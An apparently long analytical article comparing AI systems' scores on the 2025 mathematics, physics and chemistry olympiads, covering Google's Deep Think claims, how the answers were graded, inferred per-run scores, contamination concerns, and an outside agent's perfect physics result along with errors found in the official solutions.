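The outline starts by listing the column number of the uncovered square in each row. Let a be the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be picked from this list in order, with gaps allowed, and b the length of the longest decreasing one. On a grid with N rows, the number of tiles is at least N + a + b − 3. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres gives ab ≥ N, so for N = 2025, a + b is at least 90. The minimum is therefore 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112. If the uncovered squares lie along a diagonal, which is the natural first idea, a is 2025 and b is 1, and the formula gives 4,048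 tiles.

The hard part is proving the first inequality. The model instead cited a "known theorem" that probably doesn't exist, the same fault that Ivanisvili had found in the August version. The team consulted experts, who thought the answer deserved 1 to 3 points out of 7. The researchers then asked the model to rewrite its solution for an IMO jury, using only elementary techniques. This time it proved the inequality by counting the corners of the rectangles, and the researchers judged the solution correct.

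No contestant gets such a second prompt, and the problem had been public for six months, so this was not an IMO performance in the sense that the July 2025 result was. It was still a large advance, because the July version had made no real progress on the problem even with extreme amounts of computation.

The January version differed from the one Google released in February. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate base models and reports results for Google's research agent, Aletheia, with each. The agent solved four of ten research-level questions with the February model and five with the January one, although experts disagreed about one of the five. On the advanced set of IMO-ProofBench, it scored 95% with the February model and 93% with the January one.

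The base models therefore seem close in strength, but subscribers may not have had a system that scores 90%, because that score depends on the computation spent on each answer as well as on the model. *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, a Wizwand page that collects benchmark results, lists Gemini 3 Deep Think at 76.7% on the advanced set, but doesn't give the version or the amount of computation.

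## February 2026: the mathematics score and how it compares with July 2025

The version of Deep Think that Google released on 12 February 2026 averaged 81.5% on the 2025 IMO papers, slightly below the 83.3% its specially trained predecessor earned in July 2025. Google presented the upgrade mainly as a tool for research and engineering, and listed "gold-medal level performance" on IMO 2025 as one of four reasoning benchmark results. It specified "written sections" only for the physics and chemistry olympiads. The IMO is entirely written, so the mathematics claim covers the whole contest.

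### How Google ran the test

According to its evaluation note, Google ran Deep Think four times on all six problems from the 2025 contest and averaged the results. Independent experts marked the answers against accepted reference solutions.

A reference solution shows one way to solve the problem. A correct proof that uses another method also deserves full marks, so an expert still has to check the model's argument line by line. The reference mainly helps the expert confirm the final answer and see which steps need a proof.

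Google had a cheaper option in ProofAutoGrader, an automatic marker built by Luong and colleagues. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the candidate's proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines. On the advanced set of IMO-ProofBench, they found a correlation of 0.93 between its average marks for 14 public models and those of human experts, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

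Those figures compare averages over thirty problems, so an automatic marker could rank models well and still misjudge many individual proofs. That would be a serious weakness at the 2025 IMO, where one point on one proof could separate gold from silver. Luong and colleagues still regard human experts as the best judges of proofs.

Google used the default sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses each next word. For the base model of the December version, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists a default "temperature" of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 2. A model nearly always picks the most likely word at 0 but often picks others at 1.0, which is why the runs can differ.

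### 137 points in four runs

A score of 81.5% is 34.2 points out of 42, and the gold line was 35. No single script can earn 34.2 points, because the IMO marks in whole points, but an average of four scripts can come close. Four runs offer 4 × 42 = 168 points in all, and only one whole number of points fits the published percentage:

| Total over four runs | Share of 168 points | Average per run |
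|---|---|---|
| 136 | 81.0% | 34.00 |
| 137 | 81.5% | 34.25 |
| 138 | 82.1% | 34.50 |

Google has published only the average score of the four runs. If the experts gave whole marks, the runs earned 137 points in total. Everything below about the individual runs is inferred from that average.

Had all four runs reached 35, the total would be at least 140. Had none of them reached it, the total would be at most 4 × 34 = 136. Therefore at least one run reached the gold line and at least one fell short. The number that reached it could be one, two or three. Here are some of the ways to get 137:

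| Scores of the four runs | Medals a student would get for them |
|---|---|
| 35, 35, 35, 32 | Three golds, one silver |
| 35, 34, 34, 34 | One gold, three silvers |
| 36, 36, 36, 29 | Three golds, one silver |

In the first two cases, the model never scores on problem 6, the tiling problem that the July 2025 version failed to solve. In the third, it may earn partial credit there, such as the one point that MathArena's scheme gives for the right arrangement of tiles. If every run earned that point and one run scored zero on another problem, the scores would be 36, 36, 36 and 29.

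This assumes whole marks. With half points, the runs could have scored 34.5, 34.5, 34 and 34, which also total 137, and none would have earned gold.

If no run scored on problem 6, the four runs lost only three points in total on their twenty proofs of problems 1 to 5, so at least seventeen of those proofs received full marks.

Feng and colleagues include a proof by the January 2026 version that shows how a strong model can lose a point. The problem is an altered version of problem 3 from the 2024 IMO. Boys and girls alternate in an endless line, and each person chooses a positive integer. The first N people choose freely. Everyone after them must choose the number of times the previous person's number has come up so far. The task is to prove that either the boys' numbers or the girls' numbers eventually repeat in a fixed cycle.

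The model first proved that no number above a certain bound M appears more than M times. It later took the largest count among all the numbers that appear only finitely often. But there are infinitely many such numbers, and an infinite list of finite counts, such as 1, 2, 3, ..., may have no largest member. One line fixes this, because the model had already proved that numbers above M appear at most M times, and there are only finitely many other numbers to check.

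Feng and colleagues call this a minor mistake in an otherwise correct solution. A proof like that earns 6 out of 7 points on the suggested scale for IMO-ProofBench. Three such mistakes in twenty proofs would give exactly 137 points.

The marking of small slips therefore mattered more in February than in July, when the coordinators had five complete proofs and one failure to mark. Every run would have reached 35 if the February experts had forgiven three one-point slips, and perhaps none would have if the marking had been a little stricter.

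### What "gold-medal level" can mean

A student gets a medal for one total. Four runs have four totals, and Google doesn't say which rule turns them into a medal.

One rule is to compare the average score with the human medal cutoffs. Google did this in the model card for the August 2025 version, where it used the 2025 competition's cutoffs and listed Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31.6% as "No medal". By the same rule, an average of 34.25 earns silver, 0.75 points short of gold.

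Another possible rule is that at least one run must reach 35. The February version passes if the marks were whole points, but much weaker models might pass too. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that Google tested on the same problems, averaged 71.4%, or 30 points. Scores of 35, 35, 28 and 22 would give that average and include two gold-level scores. A rule that can award gold to a model with a clearly silver average is too generous. It also fits poorly with Google's use of pass@1 scores, which rule out picking the best attempt.

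Perhaps the most natural meaning is that the model usually earns gold. The published average doesn't show whether this is true, because runs scoring 35, 35, 35 and 32 have the same average as runs scoring 35, 34, 34 and 34, and only the first set is mostly golds.

Google may also have used the phrase loosely to describe scores close to the gold cutoff, and in that sense it is fair. An average of 34.25 would have been above the gold cutoff in every year from 2006 to 2024, though this comparison makes the model look better than it was, because most of the 2025 problems were relatively easy. The February version performed about as well as a student who narrowly wins or misses a gold medal.

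### The other models in the test

Google ran the competing models itself through their developers' programming interfaces, because it found no published IMO scores for them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, a product page that uses the system's later name, has the results. The points in this table assume that Google averaged four runs for every model:

| Model | Score | Total of 168 | Average of 42 | Medal for that average |
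|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 version | 81.5% | 137 | 34.25 | Silver |
| GPT-5.2, highest thinking setting | 71.4% | 120 | 30 | Silver |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high thinking setting | 14.3% | 24 | 6 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest thinking setting | None given | – | – | – |

Google left out Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because its responses came back empty. An empty response from a programming interface may be a technical failure, and the same model answered the physics paper without this problem. Its missing score in the table is therefore not evidence of how well it could do the mathematics.

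Gemini 3 Pro earned less than one complete problem's worth of points per run, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 31.6% on the same six problems. The difference in testing methods probably explains most of this apparent decline, because the older score came from MathArena's best-of-32 tournaments and Gemini 3 Pro's came from single attempts. Luong and colleagues found almost no difference when human experts marked both models on the advanced set of IMO-ProofBench, with 18.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 17.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

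The gap of 67 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and the February version could reflect both Deep Think's parallel reasoning and a newer underlying model. According to Google DeepMind, the February version runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* confirms that this model was built from Gemini 3 Pro. To isolate the effect of Deep Think, Google would have had to test Gemini 3.1 Pro without it on the same problems, and Google gives no such score.

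A contest held the month after the release is a rough substitute. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that MathArena tested several models on the 2026 US national olympiad shortly after it ended on 22 March. Like the IMO, the olympiad has six proof problems and allows nine hours in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% without Deep Think, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. A jury of three language models marked the answers, because a single model tends to score its own work too highly.

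The US and IMO papers differ in difficulty and were marked differently, so the difference between 74.4% and 81.5% doesn't measure the effect of Deep Think. But a model that earns three quarters of the marks on one olympiad is unlikely to earn only 14% on another of the same kind. Much of the 67-point gap therefore probably comes from the better base model.

GPT-5.2 is the tougher comparison. Like the February version of Deep Think, it was a general model that outsiders could use, and it scored only 4.25 points less per run, which is less than one problem is worth. Google doesn't report how much computation either system used.

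### July and February side by side

| | July 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 score | 35 points (83.3%) | 34.25 points on average (81.5%) |
| Model | Specially trained Deep Think, on Gemini 2.5 | Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Special preparation | Extra reinforcement learning, a corpus of worked solutions, general hints | Not stated |
| Graders | IMO coordinators, by the criteria for students | Independent experts, with reference solutions |
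| Number of attempts | One set of answers submitted | Four runs, all counted |
| Time limit | 4.5 hours for each paper | Not stated |
| Tools | None | Not stated |
| Were the problems already public? | For a few days at most | For about seven months |
| Did Google publish the answers? | Yes | Not stated |
| Who could use the model? | Google, and later a few mathematicians | Google AI Ultra subscribers and selected API users |

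Google does not say whether the model used tools for the mathematics score, which is a little odd because the same table marks several other benchmarks "No tools". Tools could help with an olympiad problem such as problem 6, where a program could search small grids and the pattern in the results might suggest the formula for 2,025 rows. The model would still have to prove it.

The missing information on special preparation matters more, because the February result is interesting mainly if it came from a general system. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting that improves problem-solving while the model is answering, which suggests a mode anyone can switch on rather than a separate olympiad model. But a generally available product can still have had a great deal of olympiad training. Feng and colleagues write that they trained the January 2026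 version with the key recipes developed for the July 2025 version. The February version had a different base model, but its training may still have used some of these recipes.

The scores do not show that the February version was weaker. The July version could not solve Problem 6, so in practice it could earn at most 35 points. Had it been averaged over four runs, any points lost on the other five problems would have brought its average below 35 too. Google submitted only one set of answers in July, and that set happened to lose no points on those five problems.

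The 2025 paper also has too few hard problems to rank two systems of this strength. Luong and Mirrokni report that the January 2026 version consistently scored higher on IMO-ProofBench than the July version did with the same amount of computation. That is much better evidence of progress than a three-quarter-point difference in the other direction.

### What the later result adds

The February result had the advantage that customers could use the system that earned it. The version they received in August 2025 had reached only bronze level, as Epoch AI noted at the time, but six months later subscribers had one that averaged within a point of gold.

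The February claim is easier to check than the July one because any subscriber could enter the six problems and read the proofs, although Google doesn't state whether the app uses as much computation on an answer as the test did. In July, outsiders had no access to Google's model. IMO president Dolinar said that month, in a statement quoted by Scientific American, that the organisation could not validate whether the AI results were reproducible.

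Four runs also provide more evidence about reliability than one. Suppose a model has the same chance p of writing a flawless proof for each of the first five problems, and its successes are independent. Its chance of a perfect 35 is then p⁵, which is 59% if p is 0.9 and 33% if p is 0.8. A single success, like the one in July, is unsurprising in either case, so it can't be used to determine which value of p is right.

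The February average allows a rough estimate of the chance that a given run earns gold, which the July result does not. If no run scored on problem 6, the three lost points came from one, two or three of the twenty proofs, so 85% to 95% of the proofs were flawless. Using these rates for p gives a 44% to 77% chance of gold. The estimate is rough because twenty proofs are a small sample and the five problems are not equally hard.

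The February result is open to criticism because the problems were no longer new. Full solutions had been online for months, including the five proofs that Luong and Lockhart had published. Google Cloud gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro, six months before the contest, but that date doesn't rule out later additions to the training data. When Feng and colleagues reported the January version's solution to problem 6, they did not claim that the problem was "strictly unseen".

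A developer can also benefit from an old exam without training on it. Between July and February, Google could have tried many versions of Deep Think on these six problems and kept the settings that scored best. Nothing indicates that it did, but it would hardly have had time to do this in July.

The July result is the better test of whether Google could build a system that solves new olympiad problems under contest conditions. The February result is more informative about what a paying user could expect and how often the system would succeed.

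The February score also probably didn't come mostly from memory. The solution to problem 6 was as public as the others, so a model reciting solutions should have done well there too. If it had solved problem 6 in all four runs, it would have earned 28 points and then had to lose 31 on the five easier problems to end up with 137, which is hard to believe of a model that knew the published solutions. It might have remembered the short proofs better than the long one, but that wouldn't explain why its base model earned 74.4% on the US olympiad in March, whose problems did not exist when Google released the upgrade.

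## February 2026: the physics and chemistry scores

Google ran Deep Think eight times on the three physics problems and nine chemistry problems of the 2025 theory papers, and Gemini marked the answers. According to Google DeepMind, independent experts then confirmed that both results were at gold-medal level.

Google DeepMind describes this validation in one sentence per subject. It doesn't say how many experts took part, how many of the 24 physics and 72 chemistry answers they read, or whether they marked the answers afresh or only checked Gemini's marks. It also doesn't give the score they counted as gold. Neither theory paper has an official gold cutoff, so the experts needed to set their own or make an assumption about the missing laboratory marks.

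These are the scores on Google DeepMind's product page, converted into olympiad points:

| Model | Physics | Points out of 30 | Chemistry | Points out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 version | 87.7% | 26.3 | 82.8% | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high thinking setting | 76.3% | 22.9 | 69.6% | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest thinking setting | 71.6% | 21.5 | None given | – |
| GPT-5.2, highest thinking setting | 70.5% | 21.2 | 72.0% | 43.2 |

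Claude Opus 4.6 has no chemistry score because its responses came back empty, as they had in mathematics.

Gemini 3 Pro was 67 percentage points behind Deep Think in mathematics, but only 11 behind in physics and 13 in chemistry. The marking rules probably explain much of the difference, since a physics answer that goes wrong halfway through can keep most of its marks, while a proof with a serious gap may earn one mark out of seven, or none. Deep Think's advantage looks larger when measured by marks lost. It lost 3.7 marks in physics, compared with 7.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 10.3 in chemistry, compared with 18.2.

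GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern. It was 10 points behind Deep Think in mathematics, 11 in chemistry and 17 in physics, where it came last of the four. The physics paper has many figures, but trouble reading them is unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 was only two points behind Deep Think on MMMU-Pro, a general test of understanding images together with text. Gemini, which judged the answers, may also have graded those from its own family of models more leniently, but GPT-5.2 still scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro in chemistry.

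### Reading figures and drawing answers

Solving a physics problem can depend heavily on a figure. In the first one, *Hydrogen and galaxies*, students start with the hydrogen atom and then have to use a radio spectrum to locate gas in the Milky Way.

Hydrogen gas emits radio waves at a frequency f₀ of about 1,420 MHz. If the gas is moving towards or away from the observer, the frequency shifts by Δf, and the speed along the line of sight is v = cΔf/f₀. The printed spectrum, for a direction 30° from the centre of the galaxy, has three peaks. Students read shifts of 0.03, 0.15 and 0.26 MHz off the axis, which correspond to speeds of about 6, 32 and 55 km/s.

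They also need a formula that turns speed into distance. If the gas circles the centre of the galaxy at the Sun's speed v⊙, geometry gives v = v⊙(R⊙/R − 1) sin 30°, where R⊙ and R are the distances of the Sun and the gas from the centre. Since sin 30° is one half, R = R⊙/(1 + 2v/v⊙). The next sub-problem requires a drawing.

The physics here is short, but a model can get all of it right and still lose marks by misreading the axis. In *Physics Supernova*, Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro read the three peaks five times. In three attempts it put the first peak at 0.05 MHz, which makes the speed two thirds too high. Its average error was 0.015 MHz. When they sent the figure at high resolution to a separate model used only to read it, the error fell to 0.004 MHz.

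Even the 25% tolerance for the mass of the galaxy's central bulge allows only a small misreading. Students calculate this mass as v²r/G, where v is the speed read off the curve at distance r and G is the gravitational constant. Because the speed is squared, a reading 12% too high puts the mass just outside the tolerance.

Three sub-problems on the physics paper require a graph or diagram, according to Huang. One is in this problem and two are in the second, which includes a clock powered by changes in air pressure. Google DeepMind doesn't explain how Deep Think answered these or how Gemini marked the answers. The drawings have little effect on the total because they are worth only 0.6 of the 30 points.

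Drawing is a much larger part of the chemistry exam. *ChemLabs on ChemO* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides the nine problems into 59 sub-problems, of which 17 require molecular structures and 18 are calculations. The rest require students to identify substances, fill in tables or explain how reactions proceed.

Problem 7, on the compounds in crude oil, requires both drawing and reading a figure. A gas chromatograph separates the compounds, and a mass spectrometer then breaks their molecules into charged fragments and records how much it detects at each mass. Students have to deduce the molecules from the peaks in the resulting chart. For example, two peaks 15 units apart may mean that a molecule has lost a CH₃ group, which has a mass of 15. Two of the five sub-problems require structures, two require calculations and one requires an identification.

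Xu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned almost full marks on this problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro less than half and OpenAI's o3 about a seventh. They had rewritten the drawing tasks so that a model could answer in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. For example, CC(=O)CC is butanone, a chain of four carbon atoms with an oxygen atom double-bonded to the second.

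The rewritten task differs slightly from the original. A model doesn't have to draw the molecule, but a SMILES structure gets no points unless it matches the official one, whereas olympiad markers often deduct only a couple of points for a trivial mistake. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether Deep Think answered in SMILES, in words or in some other form. The answer format matters for more than a quarter of the sub-problems, so it could affect the chemistry score far more than the physics score.

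### Gold lines for theory alone

To compare a model with medallists, researchers have to set their own gold threshold for the theory paper. *HiPhO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 13 recent physics olympiad papers, uses the lowest theory score of any gold medallist, which it gives as 19.7 out of 30 for IPhO 2025. Qiu and colleagues put that score at 19.4, but the difference doesn't matter for a model that scored 26.3.

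This rule sets a low threshold, because the gold medallist with the weakest theory score presumably made up for it with a strong experimental score. A stricter method is to rank all contestants by theory alone and award as many golds as the olympiad did. Qiu and colleagues did this for the 37 golds of IPhO 2025, which raised the gold threshold to 20.8.

The same two methods work in chemistry, because the IChO (2025) published final scores with separate theory and practical marks for every contestant. Forty students won gold, and the lowest theory score among them was 39.35 out of 60. The fortieth-best theory score among all contestants was 42.96.

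| Theory score | Physics, out of 30 | Chemistry, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest among gold medallists | 19.4 | 39.35 |
| Lowest if theory alone decided the golds | 20.8 | 42.96 |
| Median among gold medallists | 22.8 | 46.5 |
| February 2026 version | 26.3 | 49.7 |
| Best contestant | 29.2 | 57.09 |

Deep Think scored comfortably above the gold lines in both subjects and above the typical gold medallist, but well below the best students. Fifteen contestants beat its 49.7 points in chemistry. At most thirteen beat its 26.3 in physics, since Qiu and colleagues found that a score of 23.5 would have ranked 14th among the 406 contestants.

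All four models scored above the stricter line in physics. In chemistry, GPT-5.2 was just above it, and Gemini 3 Pro was between the two lines. So "gold-medal level" on a theory paper no longer distinguished Deep Think from its competitors in February 2026, and the scores are more informative than the label.

Gold scores by AI models were not rare in 2025 either. Yu and colleagues tested 30 models on the IPhO paper, and three reached gold: Gemini 2.5 Pro with 22.7 points, GPT-5 with 22.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 20.2. All three scored well below the best student, and 21 of the 37 gold medallists beat Gemini 2.5 Pro.

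The choice of exam also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached gold on 12 of the 13 exams in HiPhO but missed it on the 2025 European Physics Olympiad, scoring 14.9 against a gold line of 16.5. That exam included optics problems with figures that the solver had to interpret. Optics was Gemini 2.5 Pro's weakest field, where it earned 55% of the marks, compared with 89% in thermodynamics. Qiu and colleagues classify the three IPhO 2025 problems under modern physics, thermodynamics and dynamics, so the exam Google used had little of the material on which models scored lowest.

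### The marks missing from the laboratory

The official gold line in chemistry was 71.15 points out of 100. A student with Deep Think's theory score of 49.7 would have needed about 21.5 of the 40 practical points to reach it. Every gold medallist scored more than that on the practical, as did all but five of the 73 silver medallists. Silver would have required 7.6 practical points. The same student would still have won bronze with no practical points, since the bronze line was 43.46.

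These figures assume that the 82.8% score is a percentage of the olympiad's 60 theory points. Google DeepMind doesn't say how it weighted the nine problems, and the weights can shift a score by several points, as the earlier chemistry results show.

One physics contestant won gold with 19.4 points in theory. The laboratory part was worth 20 points, so that student's total was at most 39.4, and the gold line can't have been higher. A contestant with 26.3 points in theory would therefore have needed at most 13.1 in the laboratory to win gold.

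The real requirement was probably lower, because a perfect laboratory score is unlikely. Chandler reports that the overall winner had 43.2 points and that the student with the best theory score came second. That student scored 29.2 in theory, and so at most 14 in the laboratory. At the upper limit of the requirement, Deep Think's imaginary partner would have needed nearly that many laboratory points.

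A high theory score doesn't guarantee a high practical score. One silver medallist in chemistry scored 45.26 points in theory, more than 14 of the gold medallists did, but only 19.67 in the practical. In physics, the student with the highest experimental score finished eighth overall.

A laboratory paper tests whether students can get reliable measurements from real equipment. At IPhO 2025, besides the experiment with steel balls in sand, students built a Gouy balance, which detects a magnetic force as a small apparent change in an object's mass, and used it to measure the horizontal part of Earth's magnetic field. They had to plan the measurements, carry them out and interpret the data, whereas in a theory paper the data are already provided.

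A language model could attempt some of this in simulation. Qiu and colleagues point to the computer-based experimental exams that some physics olympiads held during the pandemic, in which contestants designed and ran simulated experiments and analysed the results. Such an exam would test experimental judgement separately from manual skill, and could include experiments too costly or dangerous for a school contest.

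### Earlier results in physics

Several groups had put AI systems through the same physics paper before Google did:

| System | Points | Who marked the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, tested by Qiu and colleagues | 21.4 out of 30 | Human experts |
| Physics Supernova | 23.5 out of 30 | Human experts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, tested by Yu and colleagues | 22.7 out of 29.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
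| P1 with the PhysicsMinions agent | 23.2 out of 30 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| February 2026 version | 26.3 out of 30 | Gemini |

Yu and colleagues left out the drawing tasks, so they scored models out of 29.4. Their test otherwise resembled Google's, with a Gemini model as the judge and eight attempts at each problem.

Physics Supernova is an agent, a program in which a language model chooses each step and can use tools. It runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its two main tools are the separate figure reader and a reviewer that checks for mistakes and physically implausible results. When Qiu and colleagues removed the tools one at a time, the score fell from 23.5 to 22.8 without the figure reader and to 22.4 without the reviewer. The model alone scored 21.4.

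The agent lost nearly half of its dropped points on the clock driven by air pressure, where it averaged 3.6 out of 6.7. Students struggled with this problem too. A score of 5 out of 10 on the whole problem was enough to place in the top tenth of contestants, and the agent averaged 6.1.

Deep Think scored 26.3 out of 30, 2.8 points more than the agent's 23.5. But the agent's result has two advantages as evidence. Former olympiad medallists helped mark it, and Huang considers it the only evaluation on this paper with both human marking and no risk of contamination.

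Qiu and colleagues also published the standard deviation of the scores over five runs, a measure of their typical distance from the average. It was 0.8 points for the agent and 1.1 for the plain model. If the scores in Google's test varied about as much, an average of eight runs would be uncertain by only 0.3 or 0.4 points. In that case, luck couldn't explain Deep Think's lead of 3.4 points over Gemini 3 Pro, but it could easily explain the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which were about 0.3 points apart.

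P1's score is odd because the model can't see figures. According to Huang, it can only guess what a figure contains or give up. P1-VL, a related model that accepts images, scored lower with the same agent, at 22.1. Huang suspects that the figures were hard enough for a model to misread, and that misreading a figure can do more harm than not seeing it. Three weeks after Google's release, Huang reported full marks on the whole paper for an agent that measured figures with Python code.

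### Earlier results in chemistry

Xu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the chemistry paper in four ways. The model scored 70.6% on its own and 75.4% with ChemLabs, a system of cooperating agents. One agent splits a problem into parts, others interpret the figures or solve particular kinds of task, and two auditors check the chemistry and then the logic. If they find an error, the solution goes back for revision.

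In the other two tests, the researchers also supplied the contents of the figures as text, which software had generated and people had checked. The plain model then scored 80.3%, and ChemLabs scored 93.6%. ChemLabs's score is higher than Deep Think's 82.8%, but students in the contest don't get such descriptions. The score is therefore better evidence of how many marks models lose by misreading figures than of how they would do in the contest.

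Two thirds of the improvement from 70.6% to 93.6% came from a single problem about cage-like molecules built around palladium. Xu and colleagues added up the raw points, so this problem makes up 29% of their total, compared with 12.5% of the olympiad's theory marks. It was also one of the plain model's worst problems. With the olympiad's more even weights, the plain model's score would rise from 70.6% to about 76%, and ChemLabs' score without the text descriptions of the figures would rise from 75.4% to about 80%.

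Deep Think's lead over ChemLabs without those descriptions is therefore about seven percentage points if Google also added up raw points, and about three if it used the official weights. The two tests also seem to have differed in strictness. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.6% in Google's test, slightly less than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored in the test by Xu and colleagues. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at chemistry, so the difference probably comes from the weights, the marking or how the models had to answer the drawing tasks.

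Xu and colleagues also compared their scores with a gold line of 75%, which they estimated from the 2021 olympiad by adding 1.28 standard deviations of 24.26 to that year's average of 43.91. A tenth of contestants would score above this line if scores followed a normal distribution. The line looks too strict compared with the 2025 results. The lowest theory score among that year's gold medallists was 65.6% of the available points, and the gold cutoff by theory rank alone was 71.6%. The plain Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw score of 70.6% was more than four points below the estimated line but above the lowest gold medallist's theory score. With the official weights, its score was above both 2025 figures.

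## March 2026: an outside test of the physics paper and of its grading

Huang, an outside researcher who had co-written the pipeline that solved five IMO problems with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, built an agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that Deep Think runs on. Three weeks after Google's release, the agent took the IPhO 2025 theory paper five times and scored 30 out of 30 each time under human marking. Deep Think had averaged 26.3, and the best student had scored 29.2.

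The study also matters for Google's scores, because Huang checked the official problems and solutions before using them and found mistakes in both.

### How the agent works

The agent works through each problem's sub-problems in order and can refer back to its earlier answers, as a student would. Because one early mistake can make all the later answers wrong, most of the design is meant to get each sub-problem right before the agent moves on.

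For problem 2, the one with the air-pressure clock, the agent handles each sub-problem in three steps:

1. The model writes four separate solutions.
2. It compares the first two, looks for errors and writes a merged solution. It does the same with the other two.
3. It merges the two results into a final answer, which it can use in later sub-problems.

In problems 1 and 3, the agent writes only two solutions per sub-problem but uses extra steps to measure figures. The model first solves the sub-problem by eye. It is then prompted to check whether the solution relies on a measurement. If so, a new conversation starts with only the figure and a description of what to measure. The model can either write Python code that finds the relevant objects and counts pixels, or rely on its own vision, which sometimes works better when a point is exactly on the grid.

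The agent measures each quantity three times and takes the median, because the code occasionally picks out the wrong object. Suppose it reads a peak at 0.03 MHz twice, then reads a neighbouring peak at 0.15 MHz by mistake. The average of 0.07 is useless, but the median is still 0.03. The model then rewrites its solution with the new value.

Huang also prepared the paper by hand, extracting the text himself because automatic text recognition often makes errors. He cropped empty background from the images and split double figures in two. Gemini uses a fixed number of tokens for each image, so this leaves more tokens for the relevant parts. He did not test how much this helped. Google doesn't describe how it gave the paper to the model.

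### A wrong sign in a quarter of the drafts

The final answers had no errors, but the drafts did. In sub-problem C.2 of the clock problem, the solver must find the tension force on a mass that has moved a small distance X from the origin. The force is proportional to X and points in the direction of the displacement, so it drives the mass further out. In 5 of 20 drafts, the model added a minus sign, which would make the force pull the mass back and the arrangement stable instead of unstable.

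The next sub-problem starts from this result. The correct formula was already in the conversation, but in 5 of 20 drafts the model added a minus sign while copying it. Huang suspects the model picked up this habit in training, because a force proportional to displacement in a physics exercise usually pulls back, like a spring.

Whenever the model merged a draft with the right sign and one with the wrong sign, it kept the right one. The agent therefore fails only if every draft is wrong. If each draft has a one in four chance of the error and the errors are independent, the chances for one sub-problem are:

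| Number of drafts | Chance that all are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.4% |

One draft of each sub-problem would get both fully right 56% of the time, and two drafts of each would do so 88% of the time. This fits Huang's rough estimate that a lighter agent with two drafts would get full marks on the whole problem about 90% of the time.

The 0.4% figure is less certain than it looks. The four drafts come from the same model and follow the same earlier answers, so an unlucky phrase in those answers could lead all four to make the same mistake. Twenty drafts are also a small sample, and if the true error rate were one half, all four drafts would fail about 6% of the time.

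### How strict was the marking?

A perfect score depends on how strictly the marker grades. The model can only write text, so for the three drawing tasks Huang asked it for a precise description and gave the marks if a student could reconstruct the drawing from it without ambiguity. He also did not deduct marks for skipped steps that an expert could easily fill in.

Huang departed from the official scheme on one sub-problem. It is worth 0.9 points and asks for the orbital speed at every distance from a galaxy's centre under MOND, a rival theory of gravity. The scheme reserves 0.1 for the behaviour at very large distances and 0.1 for the behaviour at very small ones, though the question doesn't ask for either separately. The agent didn't always give them, and Huang didn't deduct anything. A marker who followed the scheme strictly could have taken off 0.2, leaving 29.8, still more than any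 student scored. Huang has published all the solutions, so others can regrade them by a stricter standard.

The agent and Deep Think use the same base model, so a stronger base model can't explain the agent's 3.7-point lead. Measuring figures with code probably helped, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's own vision is only sometimes accurate enough. The hand-prepared paper, the corrected errors and the more forgiving marking may also have contributed. Huang could not run Deep Think himself to find out, because it was not generally available through Google's programming interface. As far as he knew, the app had no way to turn off web search, so the model could have found the solutions online.

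### Errors in the official paper

Huang found the mistakes by asking Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the problems and official solutions, then checking its objections himself. He found no public mention of the mistakes, including in the earlier AI studies of the same paper. All three could lead a judge to mark a correct answer wrong.

The first concerns the mass of the galaxy's central bulge, which students calculate as v²r/G from the speed v at a distance r on the printed curve. Nearly all the mass is supposed to lie in the bulge, so any point beyond the curve's peak should give about the same result. But the printed speed falls so fast that the calculated mass shrinks as r grows, which would require negative mass. A student who picks a point just beyond the peak and reads it perfectly gets a mass more than 25% above the official value, and a judge following the official scheme would withhold the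 last 0.1. Huang changed the scheme to compare each answer with the correct value for the chosen point.

The second is in the radio spectrum used to locate gas in the Milky Way. The paper's diagram puts the gas closer to the centre of the galaxy than the Sun is, so the gas is moving away from the Sun and the frequency of its signal should drop. But the printed spectrum has all three peaks above the normal frequency, as if the gas were approaching.

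The official solution treats the speeds as positive despite the contradiction. A solver who correctly applies the Doppler effect to the axis as printed gets negative speeds. For the peak at 55 km/s, with the Sun orbiting at roughly 220 km/s, the official method gives R = R⊙/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds of the Sun's distance from the centre. The more careful solver gets R = R⊙/(1 − 0.5), or twice the Sun's distance, and loses the marks. Huang reversed the axis label before giving the problem to his agent.

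The third is a slip of algebra in problem 3. The official solution starts from a correct formula for the thickness of a liquid film, h = 2σ/(ρv²), where σ is the surface tension, ρ the density and v a speed. The solution has already established that v = r/t and r = (2/√3)a²√(ρg/σ), where r and a are lengths, t is a time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Substituting these gives

h = 3σ²t²/(2a⁴ρ²g).

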